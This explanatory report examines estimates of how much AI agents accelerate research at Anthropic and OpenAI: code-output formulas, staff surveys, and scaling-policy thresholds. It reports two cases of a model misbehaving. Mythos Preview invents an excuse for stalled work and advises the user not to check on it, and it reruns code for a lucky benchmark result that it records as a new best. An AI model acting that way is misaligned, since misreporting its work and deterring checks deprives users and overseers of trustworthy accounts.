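M is the growth in code output and β is again the share of time spent coding before AI. The formula assumes researchers do as much other work as before, such as planning experiments and discussing results. If coding took half of their time, U = 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The same calculation gives 1.6 for late 2025 and 2.4 for early 2026. By Greenblatt's rule, a speedup of 2.8 corresponds to a research progress multiplier of about 1.8.

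U depends heavily on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he says he is very uncertain about it. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, U would be exactly 2, and if it took 60%, U would be about 3.5. Assuming that AI helps only with coding lowers the estimate. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, U would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

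The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters less here than in the earlier example, where a tool that made coding eight times faster per hour made researchers 1.8 to 4.5 times as productive, depending on σ. This is because Anthropic reported how much more code people produce, not how much faster they produce it, and total output depends partly on how they divide their time.

If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must be coding far more than eight times faster, and this frees a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, researchers spend most of the day coding, so part of the eightfold rise comes from longer hours and the hourly speedup is smaller. However, each extra line is then worth more. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that these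 effects almost cancel:

| σ between code and other work | Hourly coding speedup | Share of time spent coding now | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly luck. The effects cancel best when output has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output had grown 30-fold, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give estimates from 3.5 to 8.5. The method will therefore become less reliable if code output keeps rising.

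Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to put a lower limit on σ. Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding, and he doubts that they code more than 23 times faster, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Under Amdahl's law (σ = 0), code output couldn't even have tripled, because people would write only as much code as their other work could use. This reasoning depends on people spending their time sensibly. Someone who is sure that code can't replace judgment could take the eightfold rise as evidence that much of the new code is useless.

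### When AI helps less with the code that matters

So far every line has counted equally, but AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than high-stakes code, such as the program that runs a large training job. Kwa therefore splits coding into these two kinds and assumes the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of that for low-stakes code. He also assumes neither kind can easily replace the other.

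Suppose low-stakes and high-stakes code each took half of coding time before AI. To produce eight times as many lines overall, researchers must write low-stakes code about 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The value of their code then rises by a factor of about 6.2 instead of 8, and U falls to 2.49. If low-stakes code took 90% of coding time, U would be 2.33, and if it took 30%, U would be 2.66. Kwa considers shares below 30% or above 90% implausible.

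The cube root is a guess, and these results depend somewhat more on the elasticity than the earlier ones. With a 90% low-stakes share, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code moves U by up to 11%, but U stays slightly above 2. Kwa rejects a more extreme version, in which AI speeds up a small part of coding enormously and the rest hardly at all, because people now write very little code of any kind by hand.

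### Longer code

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and the code they added was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is longer than it needs to be by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Combining this with the split between low-stakes and high-stakes code gives a U of 1.84 to 2.08, or a multiplier of about 1.4 to 1.5.

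The correction is based on ten people using models from early 2025. Kwa argues that verbosity can't explain much more than a factor of 2 at Anthropic, because output more than tripled after AI was already writing most of the code, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose than the older ones.

He also says this argument could fail if AI writes code so fast that researchers stop reading it, because they may not notice it getting longer. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. But many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. This makes severe bloat less likely, although correct, readable code can still be longer than it needs to be.

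### Code of little use

Counting lines of AI-written code has the same dashboard problem as METR's survey, since a dashboard adds lines whether or not anyone needs it. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have programmed by hand.

He suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. Suppose a researcher spends an hour having AI build a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If the researcher chose well, the tool is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, so each of those 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary one. This rules out worthless code, but with a limit that low, most of an eightfold rise in code could still mean very little.

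Useful code can cause the same difficulty. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes clearly helped, but the company had left the errors unfixed for a long time, and it probably wouldn't have paid anyone to spend four years on them.

If coding takes half of researchers' time, the simple formula gives a U below 2 only when less than half of the new code total is worth counting. Nate Rush, a METR researcher who worked on the first trial, thinks this is quite possible. In a comment on Kwa's draft, he suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that around half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code as before, for a U of 1.6.

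### Time spent on the wrong things

Kwa's method estimates the value of code partly from the time people choose to spend on it. If they write code because AI has made it fun or convenient, the estimate is too high.

Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time coding and now spend 80%, although half would still be best. If they now produce eight times as much code, they are coding only five times faster per hour, and their other work has fallen to 40% of its old level. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, U is (8 × 0.4)^0.5, or about 1.8. If they had still spent half of their time coding, they would have produced only five times as much code, but U would have been about 2.2, so research would have progressed faster.

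Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas he thinks verbosity inflates the count by a roughly constant factor. Code review could also take up more of researchers' time, leaving them less for planning experiments. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Disagreement at METR and the missing data

Despite these problems, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' effective speed at Anthropic. He argues that the true figure could be below 2 only if at least one of the problems were very large and AI helped little with anything besides code.

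Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR don't share. Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which people the average covers. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise even if nobody worked faster. Kwa considers a large effect of this kind unlikely.

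The average also covers people who don't do research. If most of the new code went into products, Anthropic's research would speed up less than the formula implies.

Anthropic could resolve much of this with data it already has or could easily collect. Records of how researchers divided their time before and after coding agents would replace the guess about β, help estimate σ, and show whether other work had suffered. Counting research code separately, for the same group of people each quarter, would address most of Rush's concern about the average. To measure verbosity, the company could have an AI delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If the AI code shrank much more than the human code, the company could correct the eightfold figure.

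Finding out how much of the code was useful is harder. The company could check how much of it people still ran or built on after a few months, though someone may have answered an important question with a script they used only once. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long each contributor's daily output on OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI, an approach similar to METR's analysis of its own staff's Claude Code records. This avoids counting lines, but it too gives only an upper bound on the time saved.

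## Anthropic's employee survey and the fourfold claim

Kwa calculates from code output that the serial labor speedup of Anthropic's researchers was about 2.4 in early 2026. The researchers themselves gave a higher figure when Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The typical answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic first published the figure in April in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a safety report on a model that the company offered only to selected partners.

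### The question and who answered it

Anthropic published the wording nine days later in its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). In an informal Slack poll, it had asked staff for a quick estimate of how much AI systems had sped up their output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. They could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, or 20x and above. For example, 1.25x meant getting 25% more done on the team's core projects, the ones they would have worked on with or without AI.

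Limiting the question to core projects was sensible because it should exclude dashboards that nobody would have built by hand. In earlier research on its staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were small fixes that people said they would normally have put off, and those shouldn't count either.

But the limit also excludes the rest of the working week. Someone whose core projects go four times faster can correctly answer 4x even if meetings, hiring and reviewing colleagues' work take as long as before.

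The poll was also voluntary, and Anthropic told people to skip it if they hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. Staff who tried the model briefly and found little use for it were therefore unlikely to answer. Those who did answer had little experience with it, since Anthropic had released the first version internally only on February 24. People who have just received a much better model easily think of the tasks it sped up, but may not yet have noticed what slows them down now.

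### Median or geometric mean?

Anthropic's accounts of the poll differ. Both system cards call the result a geometric mean, the 130th root of the product of all 130 answers. The later essay *When AI builds itself* attributes the estimate of around 4x to the median respondent.

No respondent can have answered 4x, because the survey offered no choice between 3x and 5x. The median of the raw answers could be 4 only if exactly 65 people chose 3x or less and exactly 65 chose 5x or more. Anthropic might have interpolated between the two choices, but the essay more likely used "median" loosely.

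The difference between the geometric mean and the median could matter because the answers varied widely. In an extreme case, if 70 people had answered 2x and 60 had answered 10x, the geometric mean would be 4.2 but the median would be 2. Without the full distribution, it is safer to describe the result as a "geometric mean of about 4x", which doesn't show that half of the staff reported a fourfold gain.

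### Other models

Anthropic was already surveying staff about their use of models when it released Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported answers from 16 people. Their estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and an arithmetic mean of 2.5x.

Dividing 4 by 2.5 suggests that Mythos Preview was about 1.6 times as helpful as Opus 4.6, but the 4 is a geometric mean and the 2.5 is an ordinary mean. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so comparing two geometric means would show a larger rise. If the earlier geometric mean was near the median of 2x, the reported gain doubled in about a month. Some of the change may come from asking 130 people instead of 16. Anthropic intended the Slack poll to compare the two models directly, each against no AI, but the Opus 4.7 card gives a result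 only for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic ran no separate survey for Opus 4.7 because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. For two later models, the company's main conclusions are about capability rather than productivity. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic also concluded that the more capable Mythos 5 was still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and development, and was improving at about the expected rate. Neither conclusion contradicts the fourfold figure, since a tool can greatly increase people's output without being able to do their jobs.

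### Could it replace a new hire?

A second, smaller survey asked about replacing employees with Mythos Preview. Eighteen employees compared the model with an "L4", Anthropic's entry level for technical staff. For each ability on a list, they said whether the model already had it, would probably have it after three months of work on scaffolding (the software, tools and instructions around a model), or probably wouldn't. Anthropic asked about scaffolding so that people wouldn't judge the model only by its current tools.

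One of the 18 thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of getting there within the three months. Many more thought it had narrower abilities. About 13 thought it could already manage a day-long task with some ambiguity, and about 12 thought it could carry out a well-defined week-long task with some guidance. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, read the results as nearly even on week-long ambiguous tasks if the scaffolding work is included, but noted that most respondents did not expect a full replacement.

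Anthropic suspected that the numbers for full replacement would fall if someone talked through the answers with respondents. That had happened with the previous model, but the company didn't hold those conversations this time. One reason for the suspicion is that a respondent's answers should be consistent with each other. An L4 must be able to manage an ambiguous week-long task alone, so anyone who thinks the model can replace an L4 should also think it can manage such a task. The form was supposed to take ten minutes, and the respondents had no training in forecasting.

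The model's reported weaknesses also help explain why so few respondents voted for replacement despite a large gain in output. These included difficulty checking its own work, following instructions and judging what the organization cared about. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user asked Mythos Preview to add a feature to a dashboard, and it passed the job to a second AI agent, which never received the message. When the user asked about the delay, the model made up a technical explanation and advised against checking on the agent. The user found out more than half an hour later that no work had started. Someone who takes only a few seconds to estimate a week's speedup might easily forget to subtract delays like this.

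Anthropic did not hold the clarifying conversations for the Slack poll either. If people scale back their brief answers about replacement when they think harder, they might also scale back their brief answers about speed.

### What a real fourfold speedup would mean

Greenblatt wrote his criticism for Redwood Research before Anthropic published the wording. He mainly complained that the company didn't say which kind of productivity gain it meant. He also couldn't tell how much Anthropic believed the number, since the Mythos Preview card said the company took it seriously and found it consistent with its own experience.

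One natural reading is a serial labor speedup of 4, which would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely and believed that employees who had thought carefully about it put the speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4.

He also explained how his forecasts would change if he were wrong. His median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's coding staff, would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. His forecast for AI that matches people at AI research as a whole would move from five years away to about 2.5. Almost all of that change comes from inferring that AI must already be much closer to those milestones than he had thought if it can help that much, rather than from faster progress along the way.

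The published wording resolves part of the complaint. The question is about extra output on work that people would have done anyway, so it comes closer to measuring a serial speedup than a question about how long last week's tasks would take by hand. However, it still covers one person's projects rather than the whole company, and the important qualification is in an example that a hurried reader could miss.

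Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's estimate of how large a productivity gain would be alarming. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would double only with a gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, and the AI Futures Project's model, as he understands it, gives about 8x. Kwa guesses 3.5x, in which case a true serial speedup of 4x would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress.

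These are large disagreements about the value of labor. Greenblatt's formula produces 40x only if the exponent on labor is about 0.25, which is lower than any value he finds plausible. A shortage of compute could also produce 40x. If labor and compute start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.6, a serial speedup of 40 gives a multiplier of 2.5 and doubles overall progress. But even unlimited AI labor would then raise the multiplier to only about 2.8. That would be a striking belief for an AI company, and Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately.

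He allowed that the survey answers might mostly reflect a general feeling about how useful AI is, and that Anthropic might expect progress to double around the time those answers reach 40x. This would make the estimate more reasonable, but the 4x would no longer measure a speedup of anything in particular.

### Anthropic's own discount

Anthropic has become more openly cautious about the number. In the Opus 4.7 card, it said that the poll was somewhat useful for following a trend but that the figure itself was highly uncertain. It noted that employees answered hastily and that they have often moved to different kinds of work since models were weaker. They are therefore comparing their current week with a version of their job that they may never have done.

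Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4x. Respondents might not have thought about biases or the details of the definition, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If the staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, about 1.5, the true figure would be around 2.7x.

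The company still finds the overall claim plausible because it fits other things it has observed. Engineers merge far more code than they used to, and they correct Claude or take over from it less often. In May 2026, 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding problems succeeded, as judged by another copy of Claude, up from about 26% half a year earlier. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that Anthropic says would normally have taken a person two to three days.

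This evidence makes a substantial gain likely, but not specifically a fourfold one. A higher success rate doesn't translate into a fixed increase in output, and the crash is one task that the company selected. The code figures suggest a smaller gain. Code output per person in early 2026 was 5.8 times its old level. By Kwa's formula, that increase alone would produce a fourfold speedup if researchers had spent about 79% of their time coding before AI. If they had spent only half, AI would also have to have made the rest of their work 2.8 times faster.

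Anthropic's conclusion is also weaker than the poll result. The company claims that "a significant fraction" of technical staff do their core work multiple times faster. That could be true if a third of them were three times faster and the rest had gained very little.

### Designing a better survey

Greenblatt thinks surveys are worth improving because the beliefs of employees, managers and leaders at AI companies are among the best available evidence, especially about models that the public can't use. METR (2026) also argues for surveys as a cheap complement to other methods, but warns that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

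The first improvement would be to ask about each kind of gain separately, as METR did in its survey of technical workers. The inconsistent answers METR received showed how loosely people were reasoning. A company could ask similar overlapping questions and follow up with anyone whose answers conflict.

Precise questions are also hard to answer. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that very fast people without AI would produce different work from normal people with it. Code would still take the fast people a long time compared with other work, so they would write less of it and do more of something else. To estimate a serial speedup, a respondent has to imagine that different mix of work and judge its value, which is hard to do in a Slack poll.

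Greenblatt would therefore rather hear from employees who understand the definitions in detail and are interested in AI forecasting than from an unbiased sample. This would reduce careless answers, but people who follow these debates may already have absorbed forecasters' published estimates, including his, a drawback he doesn't dwell on. An interviewer could explain the definitions to a random group of staff, ask them the same questions, and see whether the two groups still disagree.

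Managers should be in the survey too, because an organization's speedup isn't the average of its employees' speedups. If one team prepares experiments four times faster but the team that reviews them is no quicker, people on the first team can honestly report a 4x speedup while results arrive at nearly the old pace. Anthropic says its employees now generate far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and managers are better placed than the people who had the ideas to see how many lead to results. Greenblatt also wants named leaders, such as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, to give their own estimates using a precise definition and explain their reasons.

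He would prefer an outside organization to run the interviews and ask the same questions at every AI company. Employees might speak more freely to an outsider, and the results would be comparable. The results in Anthropic's system cards are barely comparable from one model to the next. A reader of his post suggested an easier first step, in which Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project would write the questions and the companies would ask their own staff. The reader thought companies might lack the time to work out what to ask, and mentioned that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had named better data on internal acceleration as a priority for the year.

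Until someone does this, Greenblatt asks companies to publish the survey question and how long respondents spent on it, and to drop the survey from their system cards if they don't think it means much. He thinks the disagreement about the size of the current gain is unusually easy to make progress on. A credible high figure would shorten his timelines considerably, and he expects a credible low figure would lengthen the timelines of some people at Anthropic.

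## Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

How much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff matters for the company's safety rules because one of its risk thresholds is the point at which automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out stronger safeguards for that point. For instance, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for misbehavior by people or AI systems. The policy also recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

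### How the wording changed

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In March 2025, the company split these into two levels. The test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was whether a model could make two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

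Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that readers could take a doubling of progress to mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on April 2, 2026, ruled out the second reading. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but five days later it published the fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview, which would easily have met the test under the second reading.

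Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two ways to cross the threshold. One is AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
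- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest "extended" rate it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
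- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

A footnote gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, and doubling the rate means growing it about 81-fold. The footnote doesn't specify where the extra growth would come from. If compute still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one. In that case, Anthropic's "doubling" requires a research progress multiplier of 3.

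Using two baselines also makes the test stricter than the multiplier. Suppose capabilities once rose by 10 points a year without AI help, but research has become harder and people alone would now manage only 6. If AI raises the pace to 14, progress is 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI but only 1.4 times as fast as before, so Anthropic wouldn't have crossed the threshold. The threshold also depends on which years set the baseline. The pace of frontier progress across the industry nearly doubled around April 2024, so doubling a baseline from after that date could require almost twice the pace needed to double an earlier one.

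### Thresholds elsewhere

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses roughly double the pace of progress as its example of substantial acceleration. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

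| Threshold | Speedup | Compared with | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2x | The expected pace and the fastest past pace, both without significant AI help | Plausibly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About 2x | 2020 to 2024 | Yes |
| METR and Forecasting Research Institute survey | 3x | 2018 to 2024 | No |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level, April 2025 | 5x | 2024 | Yes |

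A fivefold speedup that lasted for months would be hard to mistake for the effect of one good model, but by then the feedback loop would be well under way. Anthropic wants its threshold to be crossed early in the loop, so it has to detect a much smaller change.

Forecasters in the pilot survey also connected research ability only loosely with pace. METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the experts' median chance of a threefold pace before 2029 rose only from 20% to 20.5%, while the generalists' rose from 8% to 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold pace more likely than not, but some of the generalists remained much more skeptical. These figures are uncertain because the survey had only 18 participants, but they suggest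 that an AI could come close to meeting Anthropic's replacement condition without many forecasters expecting a large acceleration.

### Building the index

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper behind the index, by Epoch AI and two Google DeepMind researchers, puts models and benchmarks on the same scale with a simple formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

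C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The original data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

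Two models can therefore have comparable scores even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they took. The formula doesn't use dates, but the frontier it produced rose roughly linearly over time, so a change in slope is a reasonable sign that the pace of progress has changed.

The test's main weakness is that it uses one number to represent every ability. Epoch AI found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images. An index with more coding tests would therefore overrate Anthropic's models, and could show an acceleration if the company had only shifted its effort toward coding.

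Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Few benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so the scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Anthropic used the mix of benchmarks it normally tracks and called this choice its greatest source of uncertainty. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score is especially imprecise.

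### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic took the best configuration of each of its models and dropped any model that didn't advance its own frontier. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a break point and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first. It did this three times, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

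With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Both lines climb about 11 points by the time of Mythos Preview, but the first does so over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5 and the second over the two months since Opus 4.6. The 4.3 ratio would have been about 2.9 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, and far higher if it had dated the model from February 24, when staff first got an early version.

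The steepest result therefore depends almost entirely on one model and its date. Anthropic tested the method first by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It then refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The system card says the first test confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. Both could be true if the bend is sometimes much smaller but never disappears.

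Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. This reasoning fails if progress would have slowed without AI. That problem didn't arise in April, because the slope had increased by about a factor of two or more. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depended on what caused the increase.

### Was it human research?

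Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled its pace, but only one directly explains the bend. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It said that external reviewers had received more detail. The section of the card it refers to describes outside tests of the model but doesn't include an outside assessment of where the gains came from.

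Interviews are better at establishing who had an idea than how soon it would have come without AI. Even if AI had let researchers test twice as many ideas, a person could have thought of every one that worked. METR's first trial also showed that skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The claim covers "the gains we can identify" but doesn't specify how much of the bend those gains explain.

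Staff estimates of their own productivity provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the interviews. Staff who used Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic had before Mythos Preview, reported a median productivity gain of 2x. Even if that was a true serial labor speedup, Greenblatt's rule converts it into overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, or 1.4 with the higher exponent. Both figures are well below 1.86 and further below 4.3. Something besides AI help, such as human ideas or more compute, therefore probably produced a large part of the bend. The check supports Anthropic's main conclusion but allows for a larger contribution from AI than the interviews suggest.

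Anthropic also argued that the slope measures past progress. Any AI help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so even an acceleration caused by AI would be evidence about those models and not the one under assessment. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt replied that this "seems backward", because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, people should expect a stronger one to cause more. He called this a minor to moderate issue. His objection is a good one to the argument as Anthropic stated it. The policy's later wording also supports him, since an acceleration that Anthropic only expects can meet the condition. But the objection matters only if AI caused much of the earlier acceleration, which Anthropic denies.

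Another reason came from Anthropic's follow-up of early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims biases the result. Such checks catch exaggerated successes but miss help that nobody thought worth reporting, and many small time savings could add up to a large speedup without any discovery.

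### Ten times the observed gain

The remaining reason was the claim that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x. Greenblatt's figure was about 5x, and part of the gap may come from assumptions that neither side stated.

The implied exponent on labor depends on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Greenblatt uses two thirds, but in the policy's example the share is one half. Doubling progress then takes a multiplier of 3, and 40x implies an exponent of about 0.30, which is at the bottom of Greenblatt's range, instead of 0.25, which is below it. The example is an illustration, so Anthropic may not have used that share.

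The two estimates also treat diminishing returns differently. Greenblatt deliberately leaves them out. Anthropic cites them as a reason that doubling progress would take far more than double the productivity, and its policy compares today's pace with the past. If research has become so much harder that people alone would now make algorithmic progress at half the old rate, then returning to twice the old overall pace would take a multiplier of 5. With Greenblatt's own exponent and shares, that requires a serial labor speedup of about 19. This is much closer to Anthropic's 40, though still less than half of it, and it depends on the steep assumption that the rate has halved.

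Taken at face value, Anthropic's claim means that a true fourfold speedup of labor makes overall progress only about 1.27 times as fast. Greenblatt's figure is 1.75. By either estimate, a fourfold speedup wouldn't double progress. The estimates differ in how much warning Anthropic would get before a doubling, because on Greenblatt's numbers one more modest improvement in its tools would be enough.

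### What the decision rested on

The most important factor in Anthropic's decision, ahead of any of these arguments, was that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. This was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic's automated research tasks could no longer help answer this question because recent models had passed the best human results on them.

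The card supports the judgment with examples. When asked to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. It did better in an outside test, where it rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that the task would take an experienced engineer several days to a week, but warned that it was unusually easy to check.

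Failures like the repeated measurements are good evidence that the model couldn't replace a researcher, but weaker evidence about pace, since a tool can speed people up a great deal even when they have to correct its mistakes. Anthropic thought a model that couldn't replace researchers was unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically. It expected that doing so would take extreme specialized abilities in core research areas, which staff would notice. Greenblatt's formula gives a reason to doubt this, because a fivefold serial speedup could come from many ordinary improvements. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

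### Later verdicts

In May 2026 METR reviewed the February risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied partly on its own later tests of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer choices, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

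Anthropic assessed the threshold again in June because Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview. It reported that Mythos 5 was about as far above the historical trend line as Mythos Preview had been. If so, progress between the two models continued at the old pace, and Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. This is fairly good evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Opus 5 in July, judging its research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5.

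The August risk report still rated the risk as low. Anthropic said it hadn't met its test, which SiliconANGLE quoted as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". But the company had become less confident, partly because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models and partly because it saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The public version of the report leaves out many of the internal measures behind this assessment.

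For Mythos 5.1, which followed that report, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling caused by AI. It placed the model above the historical line but on roughly the same trend as every frontier model since Mythos Preview, and saw no sign of "further acceleration". The policy makes a different comparison, with the pace of progress before AI helped. If the trend since April is steeper than the old one, models can stay on it while progress runs at twice that earlier pace. One model's score on the index is also too imprecise to settle the question. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169, which covers more than eight months of progress at the old rate of about 15.5 points a year.

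METR's October assessment of Anthropic estimated the acceleration at between 1.1x and 2.9x, a range that includes the threshold, and Cotra concluded that the company had already passed it. The policy's second condition is easier to meet than the system cards suggest. The cards report no "AI-attributable" doubling, but the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible.

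## OpenAI's internal measurements and uneven automation

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, give detailed figures on how the company's researchers use AI. In September, OpenAI also announced that, by its own assessment, it had built an "automated research intern". Some of the figures measure inputs to research, such as spending on AI agents, and others measure activity or outputs. None is a research progress multiplier, because none compares OpenAI's progress with the progress it would have made without AI. But they show which tasks agents help with, which a single multiplier would not show.

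### Spending and running time

OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By the fall, agents were running for several hours for every hour that a person worked:

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily agent use | More than $600 | $2,400 |
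| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the October spending, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the October running time. The dollar figures for the agents' work use the list prices that outside customers pay. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time.

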